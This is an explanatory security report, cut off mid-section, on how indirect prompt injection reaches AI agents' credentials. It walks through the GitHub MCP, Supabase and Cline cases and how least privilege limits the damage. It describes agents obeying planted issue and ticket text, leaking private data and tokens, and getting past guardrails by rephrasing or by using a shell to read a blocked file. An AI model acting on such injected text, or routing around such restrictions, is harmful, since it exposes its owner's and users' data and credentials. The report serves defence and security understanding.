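# How prompt injection reaches an AI agent's credentials, and how least privilege limits the damage

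## What an agent's credentials are and how injected text reaches them

An AI agent is a language model that a program runs in a loop and that can call tools, for example to search a mailbox, edit files, query a database or pay a bill. Most of the services behind these tools require proof of identity, so the agent or the software around it must have a credential. A credential is a secret, such as an API key, access token or password, that identifies its holder to a service. Its scope is the set of resources and actions it permits.

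Prompt injection is text that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions. This report is concerned with indirect prompt injection, in which the attacker never talks to the agent but plants the instructions in untrusted content. Untrusted content is anything an outsider can write and the agent will read, such as a web page, an email or a support ticket. The attacker may have no account on the victim's systems. His potential gain depends on what the agent can reach during that session. A session is one run of the agent, including everything it reads and every tool and credential available to it.

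### The agent loop

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the loop inside Codex CLI, an OpenAI coding agent that runs on the user's own computer. The program sends the model a prompt containing standing instructions, descriptions of the available tools and the user's request. The model responds with either a message for the user or a request for a tool call, such as running a command and reporting the output. The program, not the model, runs the command. It then adds the output to the prompt and queries the model again, repeating this until the model responds with a message instead of a tool call. One user request can involve hundreds of tool calls.

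Whatever a tool returns becomes part of the input the model uses to produce its next tool call. If the tool fetched a web page, the page's author wrote part of that input. The text also stays in the input for later calls. In Codex, each new prompt begins with an exact copy of the previous one until the conversation grows too long and the program condenses it, so a sentence that entered at the third step can still affect the fortieth.

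### Why a stranger's text can pass for the owner's

Developers try to label text by its source. Codex assigns each item in its initial prompt a role, and the roles have a fixed order of priority: system, developer, user, assistant. Text returned by a tool has its own label, and the model is supposed to use it as information and never obey it.

Role tags cannot guarantee that a language model will ignore instructions in injected text. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C compares them with the defence against SQL injection, an older attack in which someone types a database command into a web form and the database runs it. Programmers prevent this with parameterised queries, which guarantee that the database engine never interprets the user's input as a command. A language model has no separate channel for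 untrusted input. It predicts the next token from all the text so far, including the role tags.

In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) measured how much role tags affect a model's internal representation of text. They wrapped identical passages of ordinary web text in each of five role tags and trained a simple classifier to identify the tag from the model's internal activations. Because the passages were identical, the classifier could learn only the tag's effect. They then applied it to text from 200 real conversations in four openly available models. When they moved user-style text into tool tags, where an injected command would arrive, style outweighed the tag: the classifier still gave the text a 76 to 88 percent probability of being user text, and never more than 20 percent of being tool output. Simply stating that the following text came from the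 user also shifted a command's internal representation toward user text.

The researchers call this role confusion. Their best evidence that style causes it comes from a different attack, in which they inserted forged passages of model "reasoning" into requests for forbidden help. The forgeries succeeded 61 percent of the time, but only 10 percent when the researchers rewrote them to keep the argument and remove the model's characteristic phrasing. In another test, on agents with a file of secrets, theft succeeded more often when the measured confusion was higher.

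All four models in the activation study had between 20 and 120 billion parameters, and its results can't be used to predict how often a given commercial product will fail. Recent products do much better than older ones. Willison (2026), in *30 posts tagged “lethal-trifecta”*, reports a test that Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs, in which none of 720 injection attempts succeeded against three current Claude models. The models ran in the "auto mode" of Anthropic's coding agent, where software approves actions instead of the user. Willison, a software developer who has written about prompt injection since 2022, wants more independent confirmation. He doubts that any such mode could stop a malicious software package if installing it looks like a routine step in running a project's tests.

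The role-confusion work gives some reason for his caution. A model can resist an injection because it represents the text correctly as tool output, or because the text resembles attacks from its training. Ye and colleagues conclude that current defences rest mostly on the second, so an attacker may succeed by rephrasing. Willison (2025), in *Prompt injection*, summarises an October 2025 study of twelve published defences, most of which had originally reported attack success rates near zero. Attackers who could adapt their attempts got past most of the twelve more than 90 percent of the time. The 720 failures are evidence of progress, but they came from 72 scenarios, and an attacker with time can try others. It seems sensible to plan for an occasional successful injection, and what matters then is what the agent can reach.

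### Where credentials sit

| Location | How the credential gets used | What injected text could obtain |
|---|---|---|
| The prompt | A user pastes in a key, or a developer writes one into the instructions or a tool description | The key itself, which the model can repeat |
| An environment variable, a named value that the operating system passes to programs as they start | Programs that the agent launches inherit it | The key, if the agent can run a command that prints it |
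| A configuration file | A program reads it from disk | The key, if any tool can open the file |
| A logged-in browser session | The website accepts the browser as the user | Actions on the site in the user's name, without the password |
| Behind a tool that authenticates for the agent | A separate program adds the credential to each request | Any request the tool allows, but no secret to read |

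The prompt is the worst of these places because its contents spread. In *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary*, Kenney, Ahmadi and colleagues (2026) trace how a pasted key can end up in conversation history, logs, memory stores, generated code and error messages, where it can persist. They work for Corvic AI, which sells a product that keeps keys away from agents, so they have an interest in the conclusion, but the list of copies holds regardless of the product's quality. They also cite a count by GitGuardian, which sells secret detection, of about 23.8 million secrets in public code uploaded to GitHub during 2024. Nobody knows how many of those secrets still worked, but an agent that reads code will come across some of them.

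Files and environment variables are less exposed than the prompt until the agent has a shell, a tool that runs arbitrary commands. In November 2025 the security firm PromptArmor demonstrated an attack on Google's Antigravity coding tool, which Willison describes. The attackers used a web page that looked like a technical guide to instruct the agent to collect cloud-computing keys from a configuration file. Antigravity's file-reading tools were blocked from opening that file, but the agent then opened it through the shell, where the restriction did not apply, and sent the keys out through its browser. Agents can also leak secrets without an attacker. *A missing config file triggered an AI agent to leak passwords* (Udinmwen, 2026) describes a coding assistant that could not find its configuration file, read all the machine's environment variables instead and leaked working passwords.

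OpenAI's Atlas browser offers a "logged out mode" in which the agent acts without the user's credentials. Willison reports that OpenAI's security chief recommended it for any task that does not need the user's accounts.

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is one piece of infrastructure that puts credentials close to agents. Anthropic's *Introducing the Model Context Protocol* presents it as an open standard. Developers use it to expose data and services through MCP servers, and an agent connects to those servers as a client. The server may hold the credential for the service behind it. In Codex, the sandbox that confines the agent's shell does not cover MCP tools, which Bolin says must enforce their own guardrails.

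A continuous integration (CI) runner is the machine that automatically builds, tests or publishes a software project's code. It often has secrets loaded because publishing a new version requires a credential. An agent that works on the runner may be on the same machine as those secrets.

### Copying a secret and using access

An attacker may want to copy a secret and use it elsewhere later. This requires a secret that the agent can read and a way to exfiltrate it, which means moving it somewhere the attacker can read it. Many API keys and access tokens are bearer tokens, which work for anyone who holds a copy. An attacker who has copied one can keep using it without the agent until it expires or someone revokes it.

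An attacker may also have the agent use the access it already has, so he never needs to obtain the key himself. *Azure DevOps Prompt Injection Targets AI Coding Agents* (Underhill, 2026) reports an example from July 2026. Hidden text in Azure DevOps, a Microsoft service where teams keep code and track work, could steer a coding agent into accessing sensitive data with the developer's permissions.

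Misusing an agent's access can do as much harm as stealing its credentials. The misuse ends with the session, but one call can delete a database. Kenney and colleagues concede that, even with their own product, an agent that holds no secret can still carry out a destructive operation that its credential authorises. David C advises designers to judge the impact of an injection by the worst an attacker could do with direct access to the agent's tools. The cleanup also differs, because revoking a key stops a thief from using it again but does not reverse a fraudulent payment the agent has already made.

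### The lethal trifecta and what it leaves out

Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, writes that an agent is vulnerable to data theft when it combines access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and the ability to communicate externally. Removing any one of these prevents the theft, because the agent then has no private data to steal, receives no instructions from an attacker, or cannot send the data out.

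Of the three, the outbound channel is the hardest to see. It is any route by which data can leave a session, including an email, a web request, an image that loads from an outside server, or a link that the user clicks, since the address itself can carry data. The route can be indirect, as in a May 2026 case that is also in Willison's collection. Microsoft's Copilot Cowork let its agent send messages to the user's own inbox without approval. Such a message could contain an outside image, and when the user opened the message, the request for the image could carry data to an attacker. That data could include download links that OneDrive, Microsoft's file storage, had already authenticated, and such links are effectively bearer tokens.

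Willison later pointed out that his test covers only data theft. Many agents also have side-effecting tools, which change something outside the session by writing, paying, deleting or publishing. An attacker who uses injected text to get a file deleted or an invoice paid doesn't need any data back, so blocking every outbound channel for data would not stop the attack. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) therefore includes the ability to change state alongside external communication in its version of the test.

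### The confused deputy and least privilege

Computer scientists knew about the underlying problem long before language models. *The Confused Deputy*, published by Norm Hardy in 1988, tells a story he called nearly true about a compiler (a program that translates source code into runnable form) at a company that sold computer time. The engineers gave the compiler permission to write to its own directory so that it could keep usage statistics there. Users could also name a file to receive debugging output. The company's billing records were in the same directory, and one user entered the billing file's name. The operating system checked that the compiler had permission to write there and let it overwrite the bills.

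Every line of the compiler's code was correct when it was written. The compiler had authority from two sources, its own permission and that of the user who ran it, and no way to specify which one it was using for a given file. Hardy considered having it check file names but rejected the idea because there were other sensitive files and some requests to write in that directory might be legitimate. He preferred capabilities, unforgeable tickets that each name a file and grant the right to use it. A user would give the compiler a ticket for the output file, and a user with no right to the billing records would have no ticket for them.

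A confused deputy is a program tricked into using its authority for someone who lacks it. An agent that reads a stranger's email with its owner's credentials fits this description. Hardy's compiler could at least tell statistics from debugging output, but a language model may not reliably tell the stranger's request from the owner's. David C therefore calls such models "inherently confusable" and recommends limiting what a confused one can do.

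In 1975, Saltzer and Schroeder's *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* set down the principle of least privilege: every program and every user should operate with the smallest set of privileges the job requires. They valued it mainly because it limits the damage from accidents and errors. It also suits prompt injection, because it works without anyone having to decide whether an instruction is genuine. For a credential, it means a narrow scope and a short lifetime. With agents, it is hard to know what the job requires. A compiler needs nearly the same privileges every day, but an assistant may have to search a whole mailbox in the morning and send a single reply in the afternoon. Credential vaults, and rules that restrict an agent's actions once it has read untrusted text, are attempts to enforce the principle despite this difficulty.

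### One message, three assistants

Suppose the owner of a furniture shop uses an AI assistant for her email. A stranger emails the shop with a question about delivery times, followed by instructions for the assistant to find any password-reset emails, forward them to an outside address, and pay an invoice into a bank account he names. Suppose also that the injection works, and the model treats these instructions as the owner's.

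In the simplest version, the assistant has no tools, and the owner pastes in the message and asks for a summary. The stranger can corrupt the summary, for example by inserting a false claim that an invoice is overdue, but the owner would have to pay it herself. The main thing to check is whether the chat window loads outside images or displays links, since either could send private text out of the conversation.

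If the assistant also has a mailbox that it can search, read and send from, the stranger no longer needs the owner to paste anything, because the assistant opens new mail by itself. It now has private data, untrusted content and a way to send data out, and it forwards the reset emails to the stranger. Keeping the mailbox credential behind the email tool makes little difference, because anyone who opens a reset link can choose a new password. The stranger has used the mailbox to get a secret for another account, and can keep that account after the session ends. The assistant can't pay the invoice, because it has no way to make payments.

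Finally, the owner might give the assistant a payment key. If the key is in an environment variable and the assistant has a shell, the assistant can read the key and email it to the stranger, who can then spend from his own computer until someone revokes it. If a payment tool adds the key where the assistant can't read it, the assistant can't send the key to anyone, but it can still pay the invoice. Removing the assistant's ability to send email would protect the reset links but would not stop the payment. Restricting the key can stop or limit the payment. A key that can pay only suppliers the owner has already approved can't pay the stranger's bank account, and a key with a £200 daily limit caps her losses at £200 a day. With an unrestricted key, she could lose all the money in the account.

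## The GitHub connector case (May 2025): private code leaked without a stolen key

In Invariant Labs' *GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025), Marco Milanta and Luca Beurer-Kellner demonstrated an attack in which an agent published its owner's private information without anyone stealing a credential. As with the payment key in the shop example, the damage depended on what the agent's credential allowed. Invariant Labs, a security company in Zurich, sold tools for protecting agents, including two that the researchers recommend as remedies.

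GitHub is a site where developers keep code in repositories, each holding the files of one project. Anyone can read a public repository and usually file issues on it, which are bug reports or requests, but only people the owner has invited can read a private one. GitHub also publishes an MCP server, the connector in this case, which lets an agent read repositories and issues and propose changes. The server uses an access token from the user's account.

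### The demonstration

The researchers set up a test account with one public repository, which held a simple Pac-Man game, and several private ones, which held personal projects and information about the account's owner. They connected the account to Anthropic's Claude Desktop application, running Claude 4 Opus, a very recent model at the time.

Playing the outsider, they filed an issue on the game's repository. It looked like a suggestion that the game's author deserved more recognition, and it asked for details about him and his other projects. Then, playing the owner, they asked Claude to look at the open issues. Claude read the planted issue and did what it asked. It read the private repositories and put what it found into a pull request, a proposed change to a project's files, on the public repository. The owner had not accepted the change, but as heise online's *Attack via GitHub MCP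 server* points out, everyone can see a pull request on a public repository.

The pull request revealed the names of private repositories, the owner's salary and his plan to move to South America. The researchers list no source code among the leaked items, but Claude could have fetched code with the same file-reading tool. They showed that the attack can work but did not measure how often it succeeds.

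### Why the server had no bug to patch

The code of GitHub's server had no flaw, as Invariant Labs explained in its report, although the report introduced the finding as a critical vulnerability in the server. Whenever Claude called a tool, the server sent GitHub a request with the owner's token, and GitHub checked whether the token permitted it. The token permitted every request, because the owner may list the issues on his own game, read his own private files and propose a change to his own project. Nothing in the requests showed that a stranger had prompted them. The attacker never saw the token and didn't need it, because the server was already using it on Claude's behalf. Hardy's compiler likewise overwrote the billing file because it had permission to do so.

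Invariant Labs calls this a toxic agent flow, meaning a harmful sequence of tool calls set off by an indirect prompt injection. Every tool in the sequence can be trustworthy, whereas tool poisoning, an older attack, requires the attacker to tamper with a tool. In *GitHub MCP Exploited*, Willison writes that he had worried about users combining several MCP servers, one with private data, another exposed to attackers and perhaps a third that could send data out. GitHub's server alone supplied all three parts of this lethal trifecta.

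The owner had asked about one repository, so Claude needed to read only that repository's issues and perhaps its code. But the token covered his whole account, so the session could also reach all his private repositories. GitHub prevents strangers from reading private files, but it did not stop Claude from reading them on a stranger's instructions, because Claude was using the owner's token.

### What each remedy stops and costs

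A token limited to the game's repository would have prevented this leak. GitHub offers fine-grained tokens, which the user can limit to particular repositories and permissions. Claude could still have followed the instructions in the planted issue, but GitHub would have refused its requests for the private files. The agent could also still open a misleading pull request in the public repository. Narrow tokens require the owner to create and manage more of them, and they prevent the agent from doing work that spans two repositories, such as updating an application together with a private library it uses. Invariant Labs considers token permissions too rigid for agents.

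The company proposes instead that an agent should work on only one repository per session. Its product Guardrails can enforce this by blocking any tool call that names a different repository or owner from an earlier call in the session. The user keeps a single broad token and can work on any project, one at a time. In the demonstration, the rule would have stopped Claude from moving from the game's repository to a private one. Like the narrow token, the rule also blocks legitimate work across repositories, but it is easier to get around because the token remains broad. The rule only applies to calls that Guardrails can inspect, so an agent with a shell and a readable copy of the token could avoid it by contacting GitHub directly. Antigravity's agent got past a restriction on its file-reading tools in much the same way.

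The company also recommends monitoring. Its MCP-scan product can sit between the agent and its MCP servers and check and log calls as they happen. A monitor that blocks suspicious sequences of calls could have stopped the pull request, but one that only raises an alarm would have told the owner about a leak that was already public. Suspicious sequences are hard to identify, since a developer who moves a bug fix from a private project to a public one also has the agent read private files and then publish something. DevClass' *Researchers warn of prompt injection vulnerability in GitHub MCP* concludes that such products help but are not a complete fix.

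Claude Desktop already had a fourth safeguard, human approval, which by default asks the user to confirm each tool call. A user who read every request carefully could have noticed the names of private repositories, or his own salary in the text of the pull request. Invariant Labs observes that many users choose "Always Allow" and stop looking. DevClass describes this as confirmation fatigue. Approval protects people only if they check the details every time, which is a lot of work when an agent makes many calls. Checking also uses up some of the time that the agent was meant to save.

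In August, GitHub (2025) announced that the hosted version of its server would scan tool calls to public repositories for exposed secrets and block them by default. This helps prevent the theft of a key, but it would miss private information that doesn't look like a key, such as a salary or a list of project names. In December, GitHub (2025) announced that the server would remove invisible characters and other hidden text from issues and pull requests. This filter would not have removed the planted issue's text, which was in ordinary visible English.

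The December release also included an optional Lockdown mode, which would have stopped the attack. On public repositories, it withholds from the agent any issues and comments written by people without push access, the right to change the repository's files directly. Invariant Labs had said that GitHub alone could not solve the problem by patching its server, but with Lockdown mode GitHub did at least offer a way to block this version of the attack. However, outsiders write many of the issues on a public project, so the mode would leave those out when an owner asks about open issues, as this one had. DevClass had called an earlier proposal for such a filter crude because it would discard useful contributions. In its documentation, GitHub lists sorting issues from all users as one of the jobs for which a team can switch the mode off.

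An easier option was to take away the agent's ability to publish. The owner had only asked Claude to look at the issues, which requires no write access. GitHub's server has a read-only mode, and since December 2025 users have been able to load individual tools. GitHub promoted the second feature mainly as a way to shorten the prompt, but without the tool for opening pull requests, the agent also can't use one to leak data. The owner would have to turn the tool back on before asking the agent to fix anything.

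### The objection that the token was simply too broad

Many developers were unimpressed. They argued that anyone who gives an agent a token for their whole account should expect the agent to be able to do anything the token allows. A properly limited token was available and would have stopped the attack.

Beurer-Kellner agreed that overly broad tokens were part of the problem. He said people want general agents without having to give them access to one repository at a time, so they hand over broad tokens and trust the model. Other developers admitted to doing this after failing to find the right combination of GitHub's many permissions. Some reported that narrow tokens could not do certain jobs.

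The objection is correct about the cause, but it too readily treats the broad token as an obvious blunder. An ordinary program with such a token does only what its code specifies, so a developer could use one for years without trouble. The same token is much more dangerous when an agent uses it while reading messages from strangers, yet GitHub's permission screen looks the same in both cases. The weight the objection deserves depends partly on whether people kept giving agents broad tokens after the risk was public.

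### GitLost: the pattern in 2026

A similar attack appeared fourteen months later against one of GitHub's own agent products. In February 2026 GitHub began previewing Agentic Workflows, which lets a team write instructions in plain English for an agent to carry out automatically when something happens in a repository. In July, Levi reported in *GitLost* that an issue on a public repository could make such an agent reveal the contents of a private one. Levi is a researcher at Noma Security, which sells access control and monitoring for agents.

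Levi's workflow started whenever someone assigned an issue. The agent read the issue's title and body, replied in a comment, and could read the organisation's other repositories, including private ones. He wrote an issue that looked like a note from a sales executive after a customer meeting. One of its requests was a question about the README, or introductory file, of a private repository. The agent fetched the file and answered in a public comment. Expert Insights' *Researchers Trick Misconfigured GitHub AI Agent Into Leaking a Private Repo* (2026) notes that Noma used its own repositories, so no real organisation lost data.

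GitHub's guardrails blocked the request when it appeared alone, according to Expert Insights. They failed when Levi added a linking word that made it read like the next item in a task under way. Ye and colleagues warned about this kind of rephrasing.

mcp.directory's *GitLost* examines the configuration that Noma made public. The file names Claude Opus 4.6 as the model, although Expert Insights attributes the run to GitHub Copilot. The agent reached GitHub through the same MCP server as in the 2025 case, and the setup was in several ways safer than Claude Desktop had been:

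- The server was in read-only mode, so the agent could not change any repository through it.
- A separate gateway held the token where the agent could not read it.
- The agent could not post anything itself. It proposed a comment, and a separate job with its own permissions posted it.

These measures protected the token and prevented changes to the files, but the attacker only needed an agent that could read the private repository and get a comment published. The configuration restricted the agent's output to a comment but did not limit which repository's text the comment could contain. GitHub's detection step scanned the proposed output, but the comment got past it. Unlike in the 2025 case, where the owner asked the agent to look at the issue, nobody had to prompt the agent, and the workflow did not require a human to approve the reply.

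In *GitLost Flaw Lets Attackers Trick GitHub AI Agent Into Leaking Private Repos*, Levi attributes the problem to a mismatch between the agent's permissions, which covered private repositories, and its input, which came from a public one. The Invariant Labs demonstration had the same mismatch.

Developers repeated the old objection, this time with more justification. GitHub's *Cross-Repository Operations* explains that a workflow can by default read only its own repository and public ones, and that a team must supply another token or an app to reach other private repositories. The Noma researchers had therefore created the dangerous condition themselves. mcp.directory answers that a proof of concept has to create the condition it demonstrates, and that what matters is how many organisations have done the same. It expects that some have, because a single organisation-wide credential is convenient,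 but it has no count. GitLost shows that the pattern can recur in a newer product with stronger defences, but not how common it is.

Noma's recommendations include giving an agent only the permissions it needs and limiting what it can publish when it replies to an issue, according to InfoQ's *Indirect Prompt Injection Exploits GitHub's AI Agent to Leak Private Repository Data* (2026). Noma also proposed that GitHub add a warning about sharing keys between repositories to its documentation. The Next Web's *GitLost* reported in July that GitHub had not added the warning or answered questions from The Register, a technology news site.

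GitHub had already reduced one risk in June, when its *Agentic workflows no longer need a personal access token* (2026) announced that workflows could run with a built-in token, so teams no longer had to store a long-lived personal one. By November the product was generally available, with read-only access as the default. InfoQ's *GitHub Makes Agentic Workflows Generally Available with Isolation and Budget Controls* (2026) notes that its protections still depend on how a team configures each workflow. Work across private repositories still requires the extra credential. A setting limits which repositories the agent may read with it, but if a team omits the setting, it defaults to "all", which covers every repository the token can reach.

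## The Supabase case (July 2025): a database agent with an administrator key

An agent connected to an application's database may be able to reach the records of everyone who uses the application, whereas the agent in the GitHub demonstration could reach one person's projects. *Supabase MCP can leak your entire SQL database* (Willison, 2025) describes an attack on such an agent, demonstrated by General Analysis, a company that tests AI systems for security flaws. The database ran on Supabase, which hosts databases, logins and file storage for application developers. A customer's support ticket made a developer's agent copy secret tokens from the database and post them in the ticket, where the customer could read them.

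### The demonstration

Weights & Biases' *Defending against MCP prompt injection attacks*, a tutorial from a company that sells tools for AI developers, describes the customer-support system where the attack takes place. Customers wrote tickets in a web application and could see only their own. Support staff answered from a dashboard and could see only their own or their team's tickets. Developers used Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent that reached the database through Supabase's MCP server. The database also held credentials for other services in a table named integration_tokens.

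The attacker, a customer, files a support ticket containing instructions for Cursor's agent to read the token table and add its contents to the ticket as a new message. Pomerium, which sells access control, reports in *When AI Has Root* that the support staff's database role has no rights to sensitive tables. A support worker who followed the ticket's instructions therefore could not leak the tokens.

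The developer's agent could read the tokens. When the developer asked Cursor to list the latest tickets, the agent read the planted one along with the rest and followed the instructions in it. It ran one query to fetch the tokens and another to insert them into the ticket as a message, which the customer could read by reopening the ticket.

### Row-level security and why it never applied

Supabase's databases run on Postgres, a widely used database program that controls access in two steps. First, a role needs a grant before it can use a table, as Firerun's *Supabase Cuts Default Data API Access on All Projects Oct. 30* (2026) explains. Policies then determine which rows the role gets back, a step called row-level security. A policy is a condition that the database adds to every query on a table, for instance that the customer number on a ticket must match the logged-in customer's. If a customer's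 browser requests all tickets, the database returns only that customer's, even if the application's programmer forgot to filter the results.

Some jobs, such as a nightly billing run, need access to every row. For these, Supabase provides a role called service_role, which skips row-level security. Developers normally keep its key on a server, where only their own code can use it, and that code does the same thing every time it runs. In the demonstration, the agent had service_role access while it read messages from customers. The row-level security policies were correct, but the database did not apply them to the agent's queries. When the customer came back, the database did apply the policies, and they let him see the new message because it was in his own ticket.

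Supabase disputes the word "bypass". Its *Defense in Depth for MCP Servers* (2025) says that row-level security stays fully enforced, but concedes that the server may operate at a higher privilege, as it did here. The database did follow its rules, but one of those rules exempts service_role, and people's tokens still leaked. Pomerium also notes that the agent violated no database permissions, and calls the attack a classic case of the confused deputy.

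A developer can give an agent this much access without handling an administrator key. Supabase's current setup instructions have him log in to his account and approve the connection, which looks much like signing in to any other website. The server then works with his permissions as a developer.

### One database held everything the attacker needed

Willison notes that Supabase's server, like GitHub's, supplied all three conditions of the lethal trifecta by itself. The database held the secrets, and one ticket in it both contained the attacker's text and served as the outbound channel.

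This makes the theft hard to notice. The agent didn't contact an outside address, so a filter on its web traffic would have had only ordinary database queries to inspect. The tokens moved from one table to another, and the application then delivered them to the customer like any other reply. In the GitHub case, the leak was in a public pull request that the owner might come across, but here only the customer and the support staff could see the message.

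### The agent's key and the tokens it copied

The attacker obtained the contents of integration_tokens, but never the key that gave the agent access to the database. The agent could copy the tokens as easily as any other data. Applications store such tokens so they can act for their users on other services, for example by posting in a chat workspace or reading a calendar. Many are bearer tokens, which work for anyone who has them, so the attacker could keep using them after the Cursor session ended.

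The harm depends on what each leaked token gives access to in services that the database's owner doesn't run. One token might expose a calendar, while another might let the attacker change the code in a repository. Replacing the database key would not disable these tokens. The owner would have to work out which ones had leaked and revoke each with the service that issued it. The owner might also have to ask every affected user, some of whom may never have heard of Supabase or Cursor, to reconnect the service.

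An owner can limit this by keeping such secrets in a separate secrets store that the agent can't query. Encrypting the column also works if the decryption key is outside the database and the agent's role can't call a function that decrypts. The agent would then copy unreadable text into the ticket. Hashing, the one-way scrambling that websites use for passwords, won't work because the application has to send the original token to the other service. A storage policy for tokens also won't cover secrets that end up in columns not meant for them, such as a password that a customer has pasted into a ticket.

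### Supabase's response

In an online discussion in July 2025, an engineer working on Supabase's MCP server wrote that a few weeks earlier the company had begun to encourage read-only mode in its documentation and had changed the server to wrap query results in text that discourages the model from obeying instructions inside them. The published attacks then stopped working, even on less capable models. Other developers were not reassured, because a model can still ignore a warning and they wanted a limit it could not bypass.

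The engineer also complained that General Analysis had not answered Supabase's messages or followed its process for reporting flaws, which gives the company time to fix a flaw before attackers learn of it. The complaint is reasonable, since private notice might have let Supabase warn its users first. But notice could not have led to a complete fix, because the risk is, as Supabase describes it in its September post, a property of how language models interact with tools.

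That post leaves out the complaint. Its author first wanted to argue about the setup, which no security team would have approved, but then accepted that many of Supabase's users have no security team. They build applications alone by instructing an AI, and they work directly on the production database, which holds real customers' records. This group has probably grown since. *Supabase rebuilds its backend for agent-native governance* (Knight, 2026) reports that AI agents create 60 percent of Supabase's new databases.

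Supabase had also tried classifiers that look for dangerous content. It concluded that the classifiers and the warnings reduced the risk but did not eliminate it. It reported no known case of a customer losing data through MCP, although a leak of this kind could easily go unnoticed.

The company's main advice was never to connect an agent directly to production data, but to use a development or staging database, or a copy with the sensitive details disguised. This attack needed both the customer's ticket and working tokens, and a development database with invented records would have contained neither. A disguised copy is less certain to help, because it may still include the ticket text, and it protects the tokens only if whoever makes the copy remembers to replace them. The advice also rules out the task in the demonstration, since a developer can't find the latest support tickets in a database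 that has no real ones.

### What has changed since

Willison had urged Supabase to be much more explicit about these attacks, and it now is. In its current documentation, Supabase uses a malicious support ticket as an example of prompt injection. It repeats the advice about production data and recommends read-only mode for anyone who must connect to real data. It also tells developers to limit the server to one project and review each tool call before approving it.

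Read-only mode is still optional, however. The server addresses in Supabase's dashboard and documentation come with the options filled in, according to the server's README. A developer who enters the address without those options gets a server that can write to the database and reach all their projects.

Supabase made a bigger change to the credential itself. Supabase (2026) acknowledged in August that a personal access token could until then do anything the account could, across every project. It began offering scoped tokens that month, but they did not work with the MCP server at first, so a developer who connected an agent by token still had to use an account-wide one. On 6 October Supabase made scoped tokens available to everyone, with support for the MCP server. According to Firerun's *Supabase Scoped Access Tokens Reach GA, and MCP Now Honors Them* (2026), the server now checks the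 token's permissions on every tool call and runs SQL queries read-only unless the token includes permission to write. If the token lacks that permission, a developer who forgets the read-only setting no longer gives the agent write access. Existing account-wide tokens still work, and developers can create new ones.

Even a scoped token would not have stopped the agent from reading the stolen secrets. Supabase's *Personal Access Tokens* lists the permission each tool requires, and the tool that runs SQL needs only read access to "Database". None of the listed permissions is limited to a single table, so a token that lets an agent query the tickets also lets it query integration_tokens.

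One of the new scopes also had a gap. Supabase lets developers try out changes on a branch, a separate version of a project, and then merge them into production. Firerun's *Supabase Branch Merges Now Fail With Development-Only Tokens* (2026) reports that a token meant only for development branches could merge a branch and so change production. Supabase blocked such merges on 12 November for scoped tokens, but not for the older kind of token.

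Supabase now offers a design that restores row-level security for applications whose customers bring their own agents. *Give your Supabase app its own MCP server* (Barroso, Richardson and Fletcher, 2026) describes a server that runs every tool call as the signed-in user, without the service_role key. Injected text could still make the agent misuse any data that user can see. But if the agent in the demonstration had used a support worker's login, it could have listed that worker's tickets and would have got nothing from the token table.

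### What read-only mode prevents

In read-only mode, the server runs the agent's SQL as a database user that can't write. It also disables its other tools for making changes, including the ones that deploy code and merge branches. The agent in the demonstration could still have read the tokens, but it couldn't have inserted them into the ticket. Willison describes this as removing one leg of the trifecta. The mode would also have prevented the agent from deleting records if a ticket had told it to.

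Other limits would have interrupted the attack at different points:

| Change to the setup | Could the agent read the tokens? | Could it post them in the ticket? |
|---|---|---|
| Limit the server to one project | Yes, if they are in the same project as the tickets | Yes |
| Read-only mode | Yes | No |
| A database role with no rights to the token table | No | It would have none to post |
| A development database with invented data | It would find no real ones | Only in a database that customers don't use |

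The Supabase server has no setting that excludes an individual table, so a developer who wants the restricted role has to create it in Postgres and connect the agent some other way. This takes more work than adding an option to the server's URL, but it is the only one of the four measures that protects the tokens while letting the agent read real tickets.

With read-only mode alone, the tokens can still enter the model's input and may appear in the developer's chat history. They could go further through the agent's other tools, which Supabase's setting doesn't control. If the developer has also connected GitHub's MCP server with write access, instructions in the ticket could make the agent post the tokens in a comment on a public repository. If the agent has a shell, it could send them in a web request. It could also write them into a source file that the developer later publishes without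 noticing. The tokens may also leave through the database, because Postgres has extensions that make web requests from inside a query. An owner who relies on read-only mode should check that the read-only user can't call these extensions.

Supabase's September post therefore calls prompt injection the number one concern even in read-only mode. A developer who only wants a list of tickets can reduce the remaining risk by asking for it in a separate session that has read-only access to the database and no shell or other connector. The planted ticket could still distort the list, and the tokens could still leak through the chat window, but the agent would have no tool for sending them to the customer.

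## The Cline case (2026): from an issue title to a stolen publishing token

Cline is an open-source coding agent that developers install as an extension to their code editor or as a command-line program. On 17 February 2026 an outsider used one of the company's publishing tokens to release an unauthorised version of the command-line program. The token probably leaked through a flaw that the security researcher Adnan Khan had reported to Cline almost seven weeks earlier. Cline used an AI agent to sort issues filed on its GitHub repository, and a stranger could take control of the agent by writing instructions in an issue's title.

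In the GitHub and Supabase demonstrations, the agent's own credential gave access to everything that leaked. Cline's agent could not change the company's code, and the publishing tokens were not in its session.

The dates below come from Khan's *Clinejection* (2026), Cline's *Post-mortem* (2026) and, for 28 January, Bargury's *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent* (2026).

| Date | Event |
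|---|---|
| 21 December 2025 | Cline adds the issue-sorting agent |
| 1 January 2026 | Khan reports the flaw privately, through GitHub and by email |
| 8 January to 7 February | Khan tries three more times to reach the company |
| 28 January | An unknown GitHub user opens an issue with instructions for the agent in its title |
| 31 January to 3 February | Several of Cline's nightly release jobs fail in an unusual way |
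| 9 February | Khan publishes his findings, and Cline removes the agent within 30 minutes |
| 10 February | Someone tells Khan anonymously that they hold working Cline tokens, and he warns the company |
| 11 February | Cline tells Khan that it has replaced every publishing token |
| 17 February | An outsider publishes version 2.3.0 of the command-line program |

### From the title to the runner

The agent ran on GitHub Actions, which provides CI runners for projects on GitHub. A workflow is an automated job on this service. Cline had configured its issue-sorting workflow to start Claude whenever anyone with a GitHub account opened an issue. The agent was supposed to give each issue a first response and save the project's maintainers time.

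For this job, Cline gave Claude a shell, tools for reading and editing files, and web access. The workflow pasted the issue's title directly into Claude's prompt, next to Cline's instructions. Claude therefore received the stranger's words as part of its task, without even the label that marks text as tool output.

In the test title, Khan told Claude to install a software package before continuing with the issue. Packages from npm, the main public registry for JavaScript software, can include a script that runs automatically during installation. Claude requested the installation, and the script ran before the model could inspect it. The package's address also looked trustworthy because it began with the name of Cline's repository, although the code was in a fork, an outsider's copy of the project.

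Once the script was running, the attacker no longer needed to persuade a model of anything. He had an ordinary program on Cline's runner.

### The shared cache

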